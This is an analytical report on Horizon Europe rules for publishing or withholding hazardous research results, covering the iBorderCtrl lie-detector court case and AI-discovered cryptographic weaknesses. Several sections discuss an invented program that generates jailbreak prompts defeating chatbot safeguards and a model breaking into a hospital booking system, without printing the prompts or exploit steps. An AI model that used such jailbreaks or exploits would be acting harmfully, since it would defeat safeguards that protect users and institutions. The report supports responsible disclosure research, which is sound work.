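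Leaving out detail addresses that problem more directly. The university could report that certain loads defeat the scanner without describing them, which might bring the deliverable down to SEN or even make it public. But this only works if the researchers can do the project without those details. If they still have to discover the exact arrangement of cargo, their notes and files will contain it and will be just as sensitive, even if the final report is vaguer.

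The last option is to drop the task, which lets the university avoid the clearances and special computers and spend the money on research it can publish. This may be sensible if a cleared laboratory is already testing the scanner. Otherwise, the police will keep using a system that misses most of the people hidden in one kind of load, and traffickers may be the first to discover this weakness.

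## When a project may withhold results from open publication

Most Horizon Europe projects produce nothing classified, so the programme's ordinary publication rules determine what they may withhold. Researchers do not have to write a paper about a finding, but any peer-reviewed paper they publish must be free to read immediately. They may keep data closed if they give a written reason. They do not normally have to release software, although the Commission encourages it.

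The duties come from Articles 14 and 39 of the Horizon Europe regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, and the contract that each project signs gives the details. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2021), the model for these contracts, covers publicity in Article 17 and leaves the open-science terms to Annex 5. The Commission's *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022) sets out those terms. The model agreement's change history, which runs to June 2026, lists no later changes to them.

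### Whether a project has to publish a finding

Under Article 39(2) of the regulation, partners must disseminate their results "as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format", but the same sentence allows restrictions for "the protection of intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests". Without these restrictions, the duty could oblige a team to publish every jailbreak it found, because the model agreement defines results as any tangible or intangible effect of the project, including know-how and information. The partners also choose how to disseminate. REA's *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a set of questions and answers for applicants, confirms that researchers are not obliged to publish their results in papers.

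A project's own commitments can create a stricter duty to publish. Article 11 of the agreement requires partners to carry out the project as Annex 1 describes it, so a team that promised a public benchmark there cannot quietly withhold it.

Article 16 also lets the granting authority itself publish deliverables and other non-sensitive documents, including on the internet. If a team leaves a hazardous report labelled "public", the Commission could therefore post it even if the researchers had decided not to. The confidentiality duty in Article 13 covers only material that someone has identified in writing as sensitive.

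### Peer-reviewed papers

The partners must deposit the published version or the accepted manuscript of a peer-reviewed paper in a trusted repository, an online archive that meets the programme's standards, by the day the paper appears. Access must be immediate, under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the paper if they credit the authors. For books, the licence may exclude commercial use and adaptations.

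These terms have no security exception, so a team cannot limit a peer-reviewed article about an attack to vetted readers. It can instead leave out the dangerous details, delay the article, or write a private report for the affected developers.

Official sources differ on what else the team must provide so that readers can check the paper. The grant terms require information about any data, software or tools needed to validate its conclusions. They require access to these only if the call requires it, and then only as far as the partners' legitimate interests and other constraints allow. The European Commission's programme guide lists such access as a duty of all projects, "unless exceptions apply". REA tells researchers to deposit the actual data, software or tools.

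For attack research, the difference between the contract and REA's page could decide whether the code becomes public. The contract is the binding text, so a team under an ordinary call can probably meet its duty by describing the attack code and explaining how to request it. A researcher who had read only REA's page might upload the code instead.

### Research data and the grounds for closing it

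Every project that generates or reuses data needs a data management plan covering how the partners will organise, store, share and delete the data. The plan is due within six months of the project's start, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Open Science*, and the partners must keep it up to date. They must also deposit their data in a trusted repository and make it open by the deadlines in the plan, unless an exception applies.

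The wording of the exceptions below comes from Article 39(3) of the regulation. The examples are invented.

| Ground | Wording | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' interests | "legitimate interests of the beneficiaries including commercial exploitation" | A company plans to sell its collection of test questions |
| Personal data | "data protection rules, privacy" | Chat logs contain users' names and illnesses |
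| Confidentiality | "confidentiality, trade secrets" | A developer lent the team an unreleased model under a secrecy agreement |
| EU competitiveness | "Union competitive interests" | The data would help foreign rivals copy a European product |
| Security | "security rules" | The grant restricts a list of attacks on a border scanner |
| Intellectual property | "intellectual property rights" | Someone else owns the images |

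"Legitimate interests" is the broadest ground, and Annex 5 does not define it. The interests must be the partners' own, so the wording suits a company protecting its sales better than a university worried that criminals will use its data. The university could reasonably argue that its reputation would suffer if its prompts turned up in a fraud case, but it would be describing a danger to the public as a danger to itself.

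A project can cite "security rules" as grounds for withholding hazardous AI data only if a rule applies to it, such as a restriction the national experts have placed on a deliverable. A team that answered "no" to every security question may have no such rule to cite, however dangerous its dataset is.

Such a team has two other options. The regulation's list follows the words "any other constraints, such as", so unlisted reasons can also count. The grant terms also let partners keep data closed if releasing it would conflict with their obligations under the agreement. These include Article 14, which requires the "highest ethical standards", and the European code of conduct for research integrity, which makes researchers accountable for the wider impacts of their work. A team could argue that releasing prompts that still defeat a chatbot's safeguards would breach these duties. This is an interpretation,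 but unlike the commercial ground, it lets the team state its real reason for secrecy.

The principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" applies to data, not papers. It limits how much a team may withhold. If 300 records in a dataset of 4,000 are dangerous, the team should normally withhold those 300 and release the rest.

Closed data still has to be well organised and easy to find. Read literally, the grant terms allow exceptions to open access but not to depositing the data, so a team may have to put even a closed dataset in a repository, with access restricted. The public description of the dataset may leave out whatever the team needs to protect. The data management plan needs similar care because the Commission recommends publishing it, and a plan that names the vulnerable product to justify secrecy would reveal some of the protected information.

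### Code, model weights and benchmarks

Open access to software, models and algorithms is "not required but strongly recommended", according to the European Commission's programme guide. A team can therefore keep its attack code private without using any of the exceptions, unless the funding call or its own project description requires the team to release it.

The guide does not mention model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. They most naturally count as part of a "model", which the guide lists among the outputs other than data, so their release would be optional. A stricter reader could call them research data, since they are digital and the project generated them, but the guide's list makes that reading weaker.

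A benchmark combines several kinds of output. The test questions are data, so they should be open unless the team gives a reason. The program that runs the test and marks the answers is software, so its release is optional. If the scores appear in a peer-reviewed paper, that paper must be open. Preventing developers from training on the questions is a good reason to keep them secret, though the listed grounds do not mention it. A team that wants to keep its questions secret for this reason should say so in its data management plan.

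Applicants have an incentive to promise more openness than they have to. In most parts of the programme, evaluators give a proposal a higher score if it has a clear plan to adopt the recommended open-science practices. These include open software and early sharing through preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The guide asks for these practices only where appropriate, so a team can explain why it will not release attack code. But a nervous applicant may find it safer to promise everything, and evaluators will read that promise before any security expert examines the project.

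### Who decides

| Decision | Who makes it | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish a paper | The partners that own the result | Notice to the other partners |
| Whether a peer-reviewed paper is open | No one, because the agreement requires it | Immediate open access |
| Whether to close a dataset | The partners that own it | A reason in the data management plan |
| Whether to release code or weights | The partners that own them | Notice to the other partners before release |
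| Whether to release material restricted for security reasons | The granting authority | Its written approval |

A partner must give the others at least 15 days' notice before releasing results, and they have 15 days to object. An objector must show that the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests in its own results or background. If the objection succeeds, the release can go ahead only after appropriate steps to protect those interests. The partners can agree on different periods. For example, an AI consortium might choose 60 days to allow time to consult an outside expert.

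The right to object protects companies better than it protects the public. A scanner manufacturer could object to a paper on its product's weaknesses because the paper would hurt sales, even if border guards needed to know about them. A university would have a weaker case if it objected that the same paper would help traffickers, because the harm would fall on others rather than on the university.

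If the grant has no security restrictions, no official has to approve a release. The partners must tell the granting authority before any publicity that they expect to have a major media impact. A paper describing an attack that works on every well-known chatbot might require such notice. But the partners only have to inform the authority, and the duty depends on the likely press coverage, so it would not apply to a paper that contains dangerous details but is unlikely to attract much coverage.

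A team must also justify in writing why it is restricting access to a dataset, but it can release attack code that works on a hospital's systems without recording why it thinks the release is safe.

Public authorities may still have access to results that a project withholds from publication. Under Article 41 of the regulation on EUR-Lex, EU institutions can use a project's results free of charge for policy work. In Cluster 3, national authorities can do the same under an agreement that covers confidentiality and the purpose of the use. A police force could therefore request an unpublished method for defeating camera surveillance if it needed the method for its civil security policies.

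Sharing a result privately with a foreign company can be harder than publishing it. Where a call limits participation for security or strategic reasons, as SecureAI does, the European Commission's model agreement requires partners to get approval before licensing results to companies in excluded countries. The clause does not mention publication. A team might therefore need permission to license its tool for testing an attack to an American developer, but apparently not to publish a paper describing that attack.

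### Three outputs from one attack

In this invented example, a university and a software company write a program that searches for prompts that bypass chatbots' safeguards. Their grant has no security restrictions. The program produces 4,000 prompts that worked on at least one of six chatbots. The chatbots' developers have since blocked 3,700 of them, but the other 300 still work on two chatbots in public use.

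The partners may decide not to write a paper. If they do write one, they can explain how the search works, how often it succeeded and which defences helped, without printing any working prompts. The paper must be openly available on the day it is published, and its repository entry must include information about the program and the prompts, since readers need both to check the results. Although projects are advised to post a preprint, the partners should probably wait until the two remaining developers have had time to respond.

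Beneficiaries can keep the program private, sell it as a testing service or give it only to selected laboratories. They do not have to justify this in the data management plan, although the Commission recommends that the plan cover software too. If their proposal promised to release the program, they need to agree a change with the granting authority.

The prompts are research data, so they should be open by default. The partners could release the 3,700 blocked prompts, withhold the other 300, and state in the plan that these 300 still defeat safeguards on systems in use. They could also set a date there for reviewing the decision and explain how other researchers can apply for access. Before releasing the blocked prompts, the partners should check whether small changes make them work again and whether they work on older models that people have already downloaded.

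### What the open-access figure covers

The European Commission's annual report for 2025 gives a combined open-access share of 80.8% for publications, datasets and software, which have different rules. This figure cannot show how often security was the reason for closing the other 19.2%. Code that a company keeps private, patient records that a hospital protects, a dangerous attack that a team withholds and a paper that a researcher forgot to upload would all count in the same way.

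The figure is also early and incomplete. It comes mainly from projects' own reports, and by January 2026 only 40% of projects had completed a periodic report and only 14% had finished. A finding that a team never wrote up would probably not count as an output, so withholding it entirely would not lower the percentage.

By the end of 2023, officials had probably carried out security checks on about 2.5% of the proposals selected for funding. If those projects produced a typical number of outputs and closed every one, the official procedure would account for about 2.5 of the 19.2 percentage points, or roughly an eighth. The true share is probably much smaller, because the experts usually restrict individual deliverables. This rough estimate excludes teams that withhold hazardous results on their own initiative, and there is no public count of those teams.

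Projects already have to explain in their data management plans why they close a dataset, so Commission officials could, with little effort, read a sample of these plans and count how often each reason appears.

### The argument over publishing attacks

Publishing an attack helps defenders most when the researchers cannot reach all of them. Suppose an attack works on chatbots from 30 companies, and the team has contacts at four. Private warnings would protect those four companies' customers. A paper would also reach the other 26 companies, but criminals could read it on the same day. Publication therefore looks better when the fix is quick and many developers need it than when the fix takes months or nobody knows of one.

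Publication also lets other people check the claim, which matters because attack research is easy to get wrong. For example, a team may use a second AI model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and that model may count an answer as harmful because the chatbot agreed to help, even if its instructions were useless. A reported success rate of 90% might then fall to 30% when a chemist reads the answers. An outside laboratory with the code and the prompts could find this mistake quickly. If these are withheld, developers might spend months on a minor problem while a worse one goes unfixed.

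Limited access can provide some of this checking. The team could give its material to a few independent laboratories and publish the laboratories' findings. But a company with a product to protect might choose friendly laboratories, and small groups and researchers in poorer countries would often be left out.

The best argument for withholding results is that publication is irreversible, so an unnecessary delay does less harm than a dangerous release. If a team waits three months and the danger turns out to be small, it has lost only that time and perhaps the credit for being first. The argument is weaker if attackers already have the method, because secrecy then mainly protects the developer of the affected system from embarrassment. It is also weaker if the developer ignores private warnings, since a fixed publication date may be the only way to make it act.

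The three outputs also differ in how much they help an attacker. Anyone can paste a working prompt into a chatbot. Running the search program takes some technical skill, and rebuilding it from a paper takes more, although AI coding tools have made rebuilding much easier. Keeping the code private while publishing a full description of the method therefore delays attackers less than it once did, and it mostly stops the least skilled ones.

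The open-science rules do not reflect how easily each output can be misused. The prompts are usually the easiest to misuse, but they count as data, so the team should make them open unless it gives a reason not to. The team can withhold its code without explanation, even though the code is harder to use. The Commission wrote these rules for all fields, and in most of them a dataset is the safest output to share.

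For most attacks, it is probably best to warn the developers, wait for a fixed period, and then publish the method and the success rates without the prompts that still work. There is a stronger case for also withholding the method when an attack defeats every major model and has no known defence. The grant rules allow both choices. But under a grant with no security restrictions, researchers whose careers depend on publishing make the choice, and they never have to explain a decision to release. The Commission could correct this by adding one question to the data management plan about what someone could do with each output if it were public.

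## The iBorderCtrl court case over unpublished project documents

EU law gives the public a right of access to documents that EU bodies hold, including unpublished reports they receive from researchers. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist, used this right to request reports from iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project on detecting lies at EU borders. He challenged the refusal in the EU courts, which ruled in 2021 and 2023, when he was a member of the European Parliament.

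### The lie detector

iBorderCtrl ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019 and cost €4,501,877.50, all of it EU money, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. It had 13 partners in nine countries, with a technology company, European Dynamics Luxembourg, as coordinator (iBorderCtrl's *Intelligent Portable Control System Project Presentation*). The others included Manchester Metropolitan University, Leibniz University Hannover, the Hungarian police, and the Polish and Latvian border guards.

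The system had two stages. Before leaving home, travellers would register their documents and answer an animated interviewer's questions on webcam. Software would look for "micro-expressions", tiny facial movements that supposedly reveal a lie. It measured 38 features, such as left-eye blinks and increases in facial redness, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). At the border, an officer with a portable unit would check the traveller's identity and documents. The original plan on CORDIS also included lie detection during the officer's questions. Another program would combine the results into a risk rating to help the officer decide whom to check more closely.

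The partners tested the system in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Their final summary, published on CORDIS as *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes the basic concept as validated and the results of individual modules as promising, but gives no accuracy rate. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a briefing on the case, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated the lie detector's error rate, or whether it was higher for some groups.

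The Commission had said in 2019 that a technical review confirmed the detector's "statistical significance". This is consistent with the commissioner's answer, because a statistically significant result is only one that chance is unlikely to explain, and a detector that is right 55% of the time can produce one in a large enough test.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, examined the project's public documents and concluded that its lie detection was very unlikely to work in practice. They questioned its scientific validation and the idea of screening everyone for a rare behaviour. To illustrate the screening problem with invented figures, suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers are lying about something serious, and the detector catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 20% of honest people. It would flag 80 liars and 19,980 honest travellers, so only about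 one flagged person in 250 would be lying.

An unreliable detector can send thousands of honest people for extra questioning, even if it is only one part of the risk rating and officers make the final decision. Breyer adds that the only published scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers had patented the technology and were selling it through a company. No lie detectors were in use at EU borders by 2024.

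### The request and the refusal

On 5 November 2018, Breyer asked the Commission for the documents on the project's authorisation and 15 documents that the partners had produced. He applied under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission passed the request to REA, the agency that managed the grant.

REA first replied on 23 November, citing personal privacy and the partners' commercial interests. Breyer asked for a review three days later and agreed that REA could black out people's names. In its final decision on 17 January 2019, REA released parts of three documents and refused to release 11 others, while the remaining one was already public. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in case T-158/19, shows that REA based this final refusal only on commercial interests, not on security.

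The access law has an exception for public security, and REA could have argued that the reports would help smugglers get past the system. That would have made Breyer's case harder, because an overriding public interest can defeat the commercial exception but not the one for public security.

The companies were not parties to the case, so REA argued on their behalf. It said the reports contained the partners' know-how, methods and strategies, which rivals could copy or use to predict the partners' bids for contracts. It added that rivals could learn from the progress reports which steps had wasted time, and develop a similar product more cheaply. REA warned that publication might put off investors and damage the partners' reputations. It also feared that researchers would stop joining EU projects if outsiders could obtain confidential reports.

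REA denied that this left the public uninformed, because the programme required partners to share their results and supply summaries for publication. It pointed out that iBorderCtrl was testing technology, not deploying a working system, and said the project had taken fundamental rights into account. According to Breyer, REA's lawyer said at the hearing, "Democratic control of research funding is not necessary".

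The commercial argument for withholding documents is strongest for those describing the system's design, because a small company may have little else to sell. It is weaker for ethics and legal reports. REA's concern about reputation could apply to almost any embarrassing finding.

### What the General Court decided

The court gave judgment on 15 December 2021. Under its test, an agency must first check whether a document falls under an exception. It must then explain how disclosure would harm the protected interest, and the risk must be real, not hypothetical. If only part of the document would cause harm, the agency must release the rest. An overriding public interest can still require disclosure of the harmful part, but the person requesting the document must prove that interest.

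The grant agreement marked most of the documents confidential. The EU General Court accepted this as a sign that they might be commercially sensitive, but ruled that the label alone could not justify refusing access. REA still had to examine what each document contained.

The judges read the documents themselves and found that REA had withheld too much from nine of the 14 in dispute.

| Documents | Parts REA was wrong to withhold | Parts that could stay closed |
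|---|---|---|
| Two ethics reports and a legal review | Border policy, existing law and general ethical questions | How these applied to iBorderCtrl, including false positives and negatives |
| Ethics adviser's appointment | Everything except personal data, on the reasons REA gave | Personal data |
| Requirements report and system design | Border procedures and existing technology | The partners' technical solutions and overall design |
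| Data-collection devices | Descriptions of products on the market | The partners' advice on which to use |
| Two communication plans | Most promotion to people other than business partners | Strategy for finding business partners |
| Quality plan and four progress reports | Nothing | Everything |

The court also faulted REA for never answering the request for the authorisation papers. It annulled these parts of the decision but left REA to choose which passages to release. REA later gave Breyer many documents with large sections blacked out.

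One of the communication plans shows the risk of letting an agency and its grant holders decide alone what is commercially sensitive. Breyer recovered the plan's blacked-out text by technical means and published it before the judgment. According to the briefing, the text showed that the partners expected to need a new legal basis for using their technology at borders, and planned to promote such reforms to members of the European Parliament and others. The judges criticised Breyer for not waiting for their ruling and made him pay the costs this had caused. But they found that REA had been wrong to treat all the hidden text as commercially sensitive.

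### The public interest and the appeal

Breyer argued that the public interest should override the partners' commercial interests. He said the EU had paid for the whole project, other scientists needed to test its claims, and the technology threatened fundamental rights. The EU General Court agreed that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but ruled that this debate could be based on the results the partners would publish.

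That reasoning holds only if the published results are informative. The final summary on CORDIS is a poor basis for the debate because it describes the tests as successful but does not give the detector's error rate. The partners also published scientific papers, but papers by a system's developers cannot replace an independent test.

Breyer appealed in February 2022. He accepted that the remaining material was commercial and argued only that the public interest outweighed the commercial interests. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 in case C-135/22 P. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, the judges accepted that EU funding can create a genuine public interest in a project's documents, but considered this too general a reason to override the exception.

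The Court of Justice also found two legal errors in the General Court's judgment. The General Court had treated the right of EU institutions and national governments to see project results as a safeguard for the public, but these bodies must keep the information confidential, so their access does not inform anyone else. The General Court had also relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this duty does not prove the partners comply with it, and cannot justify refusing documents that people need to check whether they do. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had made both points only as additional reasons.

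The freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, in its statement *EU*, criticised the Court of Justice for postponing public scrutiny until after the research. It nevertheless welcomed three principles: agencies may withhold only a project's "tools and technologies" as trade secrets, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can request documents while a project is still running. Patrick Breyer lists the same principles in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*.

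The first of these overstates what an agency must release. The General Court also let REA withhold the partners' quality-control procedures, their division of work and their plans for finding business partners. De Bandt describes the appeal ruling as a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest, which seems closer to the outcome.

### What outsiders can check

After both judgments, an outside researcher can read iBorderCtrl's general discussion of ethics and law but not the analysis of its own risks. The closed material includes the pages that someone assessing the system's safety would want first, in which the partners discuss false positives (honest travellers flagged as liars) and false negatives (liars the system misses).

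Even full disclosure might not have shown whether the detector worked. If the project never evaluated the detector's error rate, as the commissioner said, the secret reports may contain no reliable figure. REA told the court that only border guards and project staff could take part in the tests, which Breyer disputed. If REA was right, most of the people tested were probably acting. A detector that can spot a colleague's made-up story may still miss a practised smuggler, and may flag a frightened traveller.

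The access law therefore gives outsiders limited help in checking an AI system. It covers documents an agency already holds, but outsiders cannot use it to make a project run a missing test or to get the software they would need to run their own. It is also slow. Breyer's first judgment came more than three years after the request and more than two years after the project had ended.

The Commission could improve outside scrutiny by requiring a public deliverable on error rates whenever a project tests AI on people. Partners would know about this duty before they signed, and could report how often a system fails without revealing how it works. For a border system, they might still have to withhold the exact conditions that cause failures for security reasons, which the experts could assess separately from any commercial ones.

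### A similar request under Horizon Europe

The same access law would apply to documents from Horizon Europe projects, because it covers every document an agency holds. Horizon Europe has replaced the confidentiality rules that REA cited, but its grant agreements still protect sensitive material. An agency would probably still have to examine each document, and could still withhold a system's technical design.

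The case left open whether an agency can refuse access to confidential project documents as a group. REA asked the General Court to recognise a general presumption against releasing them. The court did not decide whether one exists, because REA had examined the documents individually. If a later court recognised such a presumption, obtaining these documents would become much harder.

Ethics reports might also be harder to obtain, because an agency could cite the Horizon Europe rule on the confidentiality of ethics procedures. After the iBorderCtrl judgment, the agency would take a risk if it relied on that rule without explaining what harm disclosure would cause.

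Horizon Europe's wider security check makes the agency more likely than before to refuse access to project documents on security grounds. But even a refusal could help outsiders find out why a deliverable is labelled SEN (sensitive), because the agency has to name the legal exception it is using.

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)266* (2024) gives no separate figure for requests for documents about AI projects, so it is hard to tell how often people make them. The Commission received 7,274 initial requests for documents in 2023, and its research department accounted for less than 5% of them. The report lists the iBorderCtrl appeal among the year's rulings on overriding public interest.

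A new request for the iBorderCtrl documents might now do better than the first. The partners' confidentiality duty lasted four years after the project's planned 36 months, so it expired at the end of August 2023, a week before the appeal judgment. The judges were reviewing a refusal from January 2019, when the duty still applied. The EU General Court noted that an agency must reconsider a refusal if someone asks again and circumstances have changed. REA could still argue that the documents are commercially valuable, but it would have to explain why rivals would benefit from progress reports that are now at least seven years old.

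## A dangerous finding made after the grant is signed

The national experts examine a research plan, but a project's most dangerous result may be unplanned. After the grant is signed, the partners must report certain changes, and the Commission can add restrictions, investigate breaches and end the grant. Most of these steps begin only if someone in the project reports the finding.

| Step | Who starts it | Does it depend on the project reporting itself? | Time limit |
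|---|---|---|---|
| Informing the granting authority | The partners | Yes | "Immediately" |
| Review by the security advisory board | The board, if there is one | Partly, since the partners supply the material | None stated |
| Amending the agreement | Either side | Mostly | 45 days to reply |
| Changing a deliverable's classification | Usually the partners or the board | Mostly | None stated |
| Revising deliverables of an ended project | Not stated | Probably | None stated |
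| Investigating a breach | The Commission | No, but someone has to notice the breach | None stated |
| Terminating the grant | The granting authority | No, but it needs grounds | 30 days for the partners to respond |

Suppose the invented Finnish, Czech and Portuguese consortium answered "no" to every security question and nobody objected, so its grant agreement has no security section. In month 20, a model using the consortium's software breaks into the copy of the hospital booking system through an unpublished flaw. Real hospitals use the same system, and the partners have promised to release their software and tasks in month 24.

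### Telling the granting authority

Article 19.3 of the European Commission's model grant agreement (June 2026 version) requires partners to report events likely to affect or delay the project. They must also report circumstances that affect the decision to award the grant or their compliance with the agreement. The article does not mention dangerous results. The three partners could argue that they have nothing to report, because finding weaknesses is the purpose of their project.

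The case for reporting the flaw is stronger. The researchers won the grant after telling the Commission that their results had no potential for misuse, which is now clearly wrong. The flaw also affects their compliance with the project description, because they can't release everything they promised without endangering hospitals.

A partner that reports a dangerous finding to the funder must also inform all the other partners under Article 19.3 of the grant agreement, which in a project the size of cPAID would mean 18 organisations. The agreement also requires official messages to go through the EU's online grant portal. The safest first message would therefore be that the project has a sensitive finding and needs a secure way to send the details.

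Reporting also carries a risk for the partners. The granting authority may terminate a grant if a change to the project calls the award into question, even if nobody has broken a rule. It would probably prefer to restrict one deliverable, but a coordinator can't be sure of that. But failing to provide required information can also be grounds for reducing or ending the grant.

### The advisory board

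A security advisory board could catch a hazard that the researchers have missed. The European Commission's security template asks the board to propose changes of classification and "other timely measures" against misuse. However, a project without classified information needs a board only if the national experts ask for one, and they never saw this proposal.

Even a good board might act too late, because it reviews deliverables. In month 20 the flaw is recorded only in log files and a few researchers' messages, and the deliverable is four months away. A conference paper may never reach the board. Projects that have a board could ask it to read papers and code before release, and agree on a way to consult it within a day or two.

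### Changing the restrictions

To restrict the software, the partners would ask to amend the agreement. According to the Commission's slides, *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* (November 2025), DG HOME assesses amendment requests and involves project officers and the advisory board. The side that receives a request has 45 days to accept or refuse it. This period can be extended, and if the authority asks for more information, it starts when that information arrives. If no reply comes, the request counts as refused.

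A request made in month 20 would probably get an answer before the release date, but one made in month 23 might not. If no answer has come by the release date, the partners should hold the software back and explain the delay.

The outcome is less clear if the Commission wants a restriction and the partners refuse, because an amendment needs both sides' signatures. Under the agreement, security-sensitive information must meet requirements "imposed by the granting authority", but the text does not specify whether the authority can add new ones after signature. The matching clause on ethics expressly includes requirements that follow later checks, reviews or audits. The Commission therefore seems to have a firmer right to add ethics conditions during a project than to add security conditions. In practice, it also has financial leverage, because advance payments remain EU property until the final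 payment.

If a project already has a security section, the partners can change its list of restricted deliverables with the authority's prior written approval. For classified results, the Commission decides, as originator. A change can also relax the restrictions. Once the maker of the booking system had fixed the flaw and hospitals had installed the update, the Commission could let the partners publish a report labelled SEN.

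Raising the classification level is harder. If the Commission classified the flaw as CONFIDENTIAL, the three partners would hold information they had no clearance to keep, on computers nobody had approved for it. They might have to hand over their own finding and stop work on it.

### After the project ends

HaDEA tells applicants that the rules on classified information continue to apply after a project ends. The Commission's slides also list revising deliverables from ended projects among the later tasks. They don't specify who starts a revision, or who pays researchers for the work once the grant has run out.

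The duty to report new circumstances may end with the project. Under the model agreement, partners must answer information requests and keep their contact details up to date "during the action or afterwards", but the reporting duty has no such wording.

A harmless AI deliverable can become dangerous as models improve. Without any change to its code, the consortium's software might help a 2026 model complete 10 of the 150 break-in tasks and a 2028 model complete 120. The partners would apparently have no contractual duty to tell anyone.

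Project partners could even have to promote hazardous software. For up to four years after the project, they must do their best to get their results used. If nobody has used a result within a year, they must look for interested parties on the Commission's Horizon Results Platform, unless the granting authority agrees otherwise in writing. A team with a hazardous tool should ask for that agreement before the project ends.

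### Investigation and termination

Chondrogianni describes security checks during or after a project as the last step of the security appraisal, to be used "where appropriate". The granting authority can examine deliverables, bring in outside experts and visit laboratories. The Commission's security directorate, HR.DS, investigates breaches in cooperation with member states. None of this requires the partners to report a problem themselves, but an official needs some reason to look. The line on screened proposals in the 2023 annual report gives no figure for these later checks.

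The authority can reduce, suspend or terminate the grant for a serious breach of the security rules. Before suspending or terminating it, the authority must send a letter and give the partners 30 days to respond. If nobody opens the letter in the portal, it counts as read after 10 days, so the process could take 40 days or more.

Termination ends the funding, but the partners still own their results. Their confidentiality duties continue, and they must compensate the authority for damage they cause deliberately or through gross negligence. Compensation normally excludes indirect losses, unless the damage comes from a breach of confidentiality. These terms give a university's lawyers good reason to take a SEN label seriously. They have much less effect on a project with no restrictions to breach, such as the one in the example.

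### A preprint already online

If the Portuguese partner had posted a preprint in month 19 with enough detail for a reader to find the same flaw, the grant rules could do little about it. Under Article 13 of the model agreement, the ordinary duty of confidentiality ends when information becomes public without a breach. Posting the preprint would have broken no restriction, so a SEN label added in month 20 would not make its contents confidential again.

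If the material had already been restricted, posting it would have been a breach. The other partners would still have to protect it, and the authority could cut the grant. Classified information stays protected until the Commission declassifies it, even after a leak. But these rules don't bind people outside the project who have downloaded the paper.

The partners can still limit the damage. They should warn the maker of the booking system the same day, since attackers may already be reading the preprint. They can ask the server to withdraw the preprint, although servers often keep earlier versions available and other sites may have copies. They can also withhold unpublished material, such as the software, the log files and the exact commands. Withholding it helps most if the preprint describes a general method that a reader would still need weeks to turn into an attack.

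A public withdrawal can draw attention to the dangerous passage. If few people have read the paper, quietly replacing it with a less detailed version may be safer while the maker prepares a fix.

### The attack on HAWK

Two discoveries from 2026, both made without EU funding, are a more realistic test. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and was not yet in use. Its designers included researchers at Leiden and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

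HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that no earlier attack had used, and this reduced the search for the secret key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

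Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published its paper and notified the standards body's public mailing list simultaneously. The released code can recover a key for HAWK's smallest version in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

No such case is on record, so what a Horizon Europe consortium would have had to do must be inferred from the rules. The work would have fit best under the 2025 topic on the security of post-quantum cryptography. The Commission flagged that topic, so the national experts would have seen the plan and known that the project might break something.

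If the grant had carried no restrictions, the consortium would probably have had no duty to report the attack under Article 19.3, because the Commission had paid it to find attacks. The result was clearly likely to have a major media impact, so the consortium would have had to inform the authority before publicising it. It would also have had to give its own partners 15 days' notice of publication. It would have had to warn HAWK's designers only if they belonged to the consortium, and even then with only 15 days' notice, compared with the four weeks or more that Anthropic gave them.

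The lighter version of the rules works better for this finding. If the experts had labelled all new attacks SEN, the consortium would have needed written approval to tell the designers, the US standards body or anyone else not on its list. The restriction would have protected nobody, because HAWK had no users, and it could have let others keep building on a weak design.

The same post describes a second attack found by the model, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The model took about a week to find it, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A consortium that must report "immediately" would have to decide whether to do so before or after such checking. Reporting every unchecked claim by a model would overwhelm officials with false alarms, but an early warning marked "unconfirmed" seems worth the trouble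 when the possible attack is on a system in use.

### The weaknesses announced in December

In a July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for real systems. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a partial answer on 5 December, when they said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

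By then, US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. According to Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, the European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines for the switch. The joint statement names only the US government.

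Again by inference, a Horizon Europe consortium with the same finding would have faced these steps:

1. It would have had to inform the granting authority at once, because a finding of this kind would change the basis on which the Commission awarded the grant. The details should not go through the ordinary portal.
2. The Commission would probably have classified the finding as CONFIDENTIAL or higher, since disclosure could help serious crime and damage major organisations.
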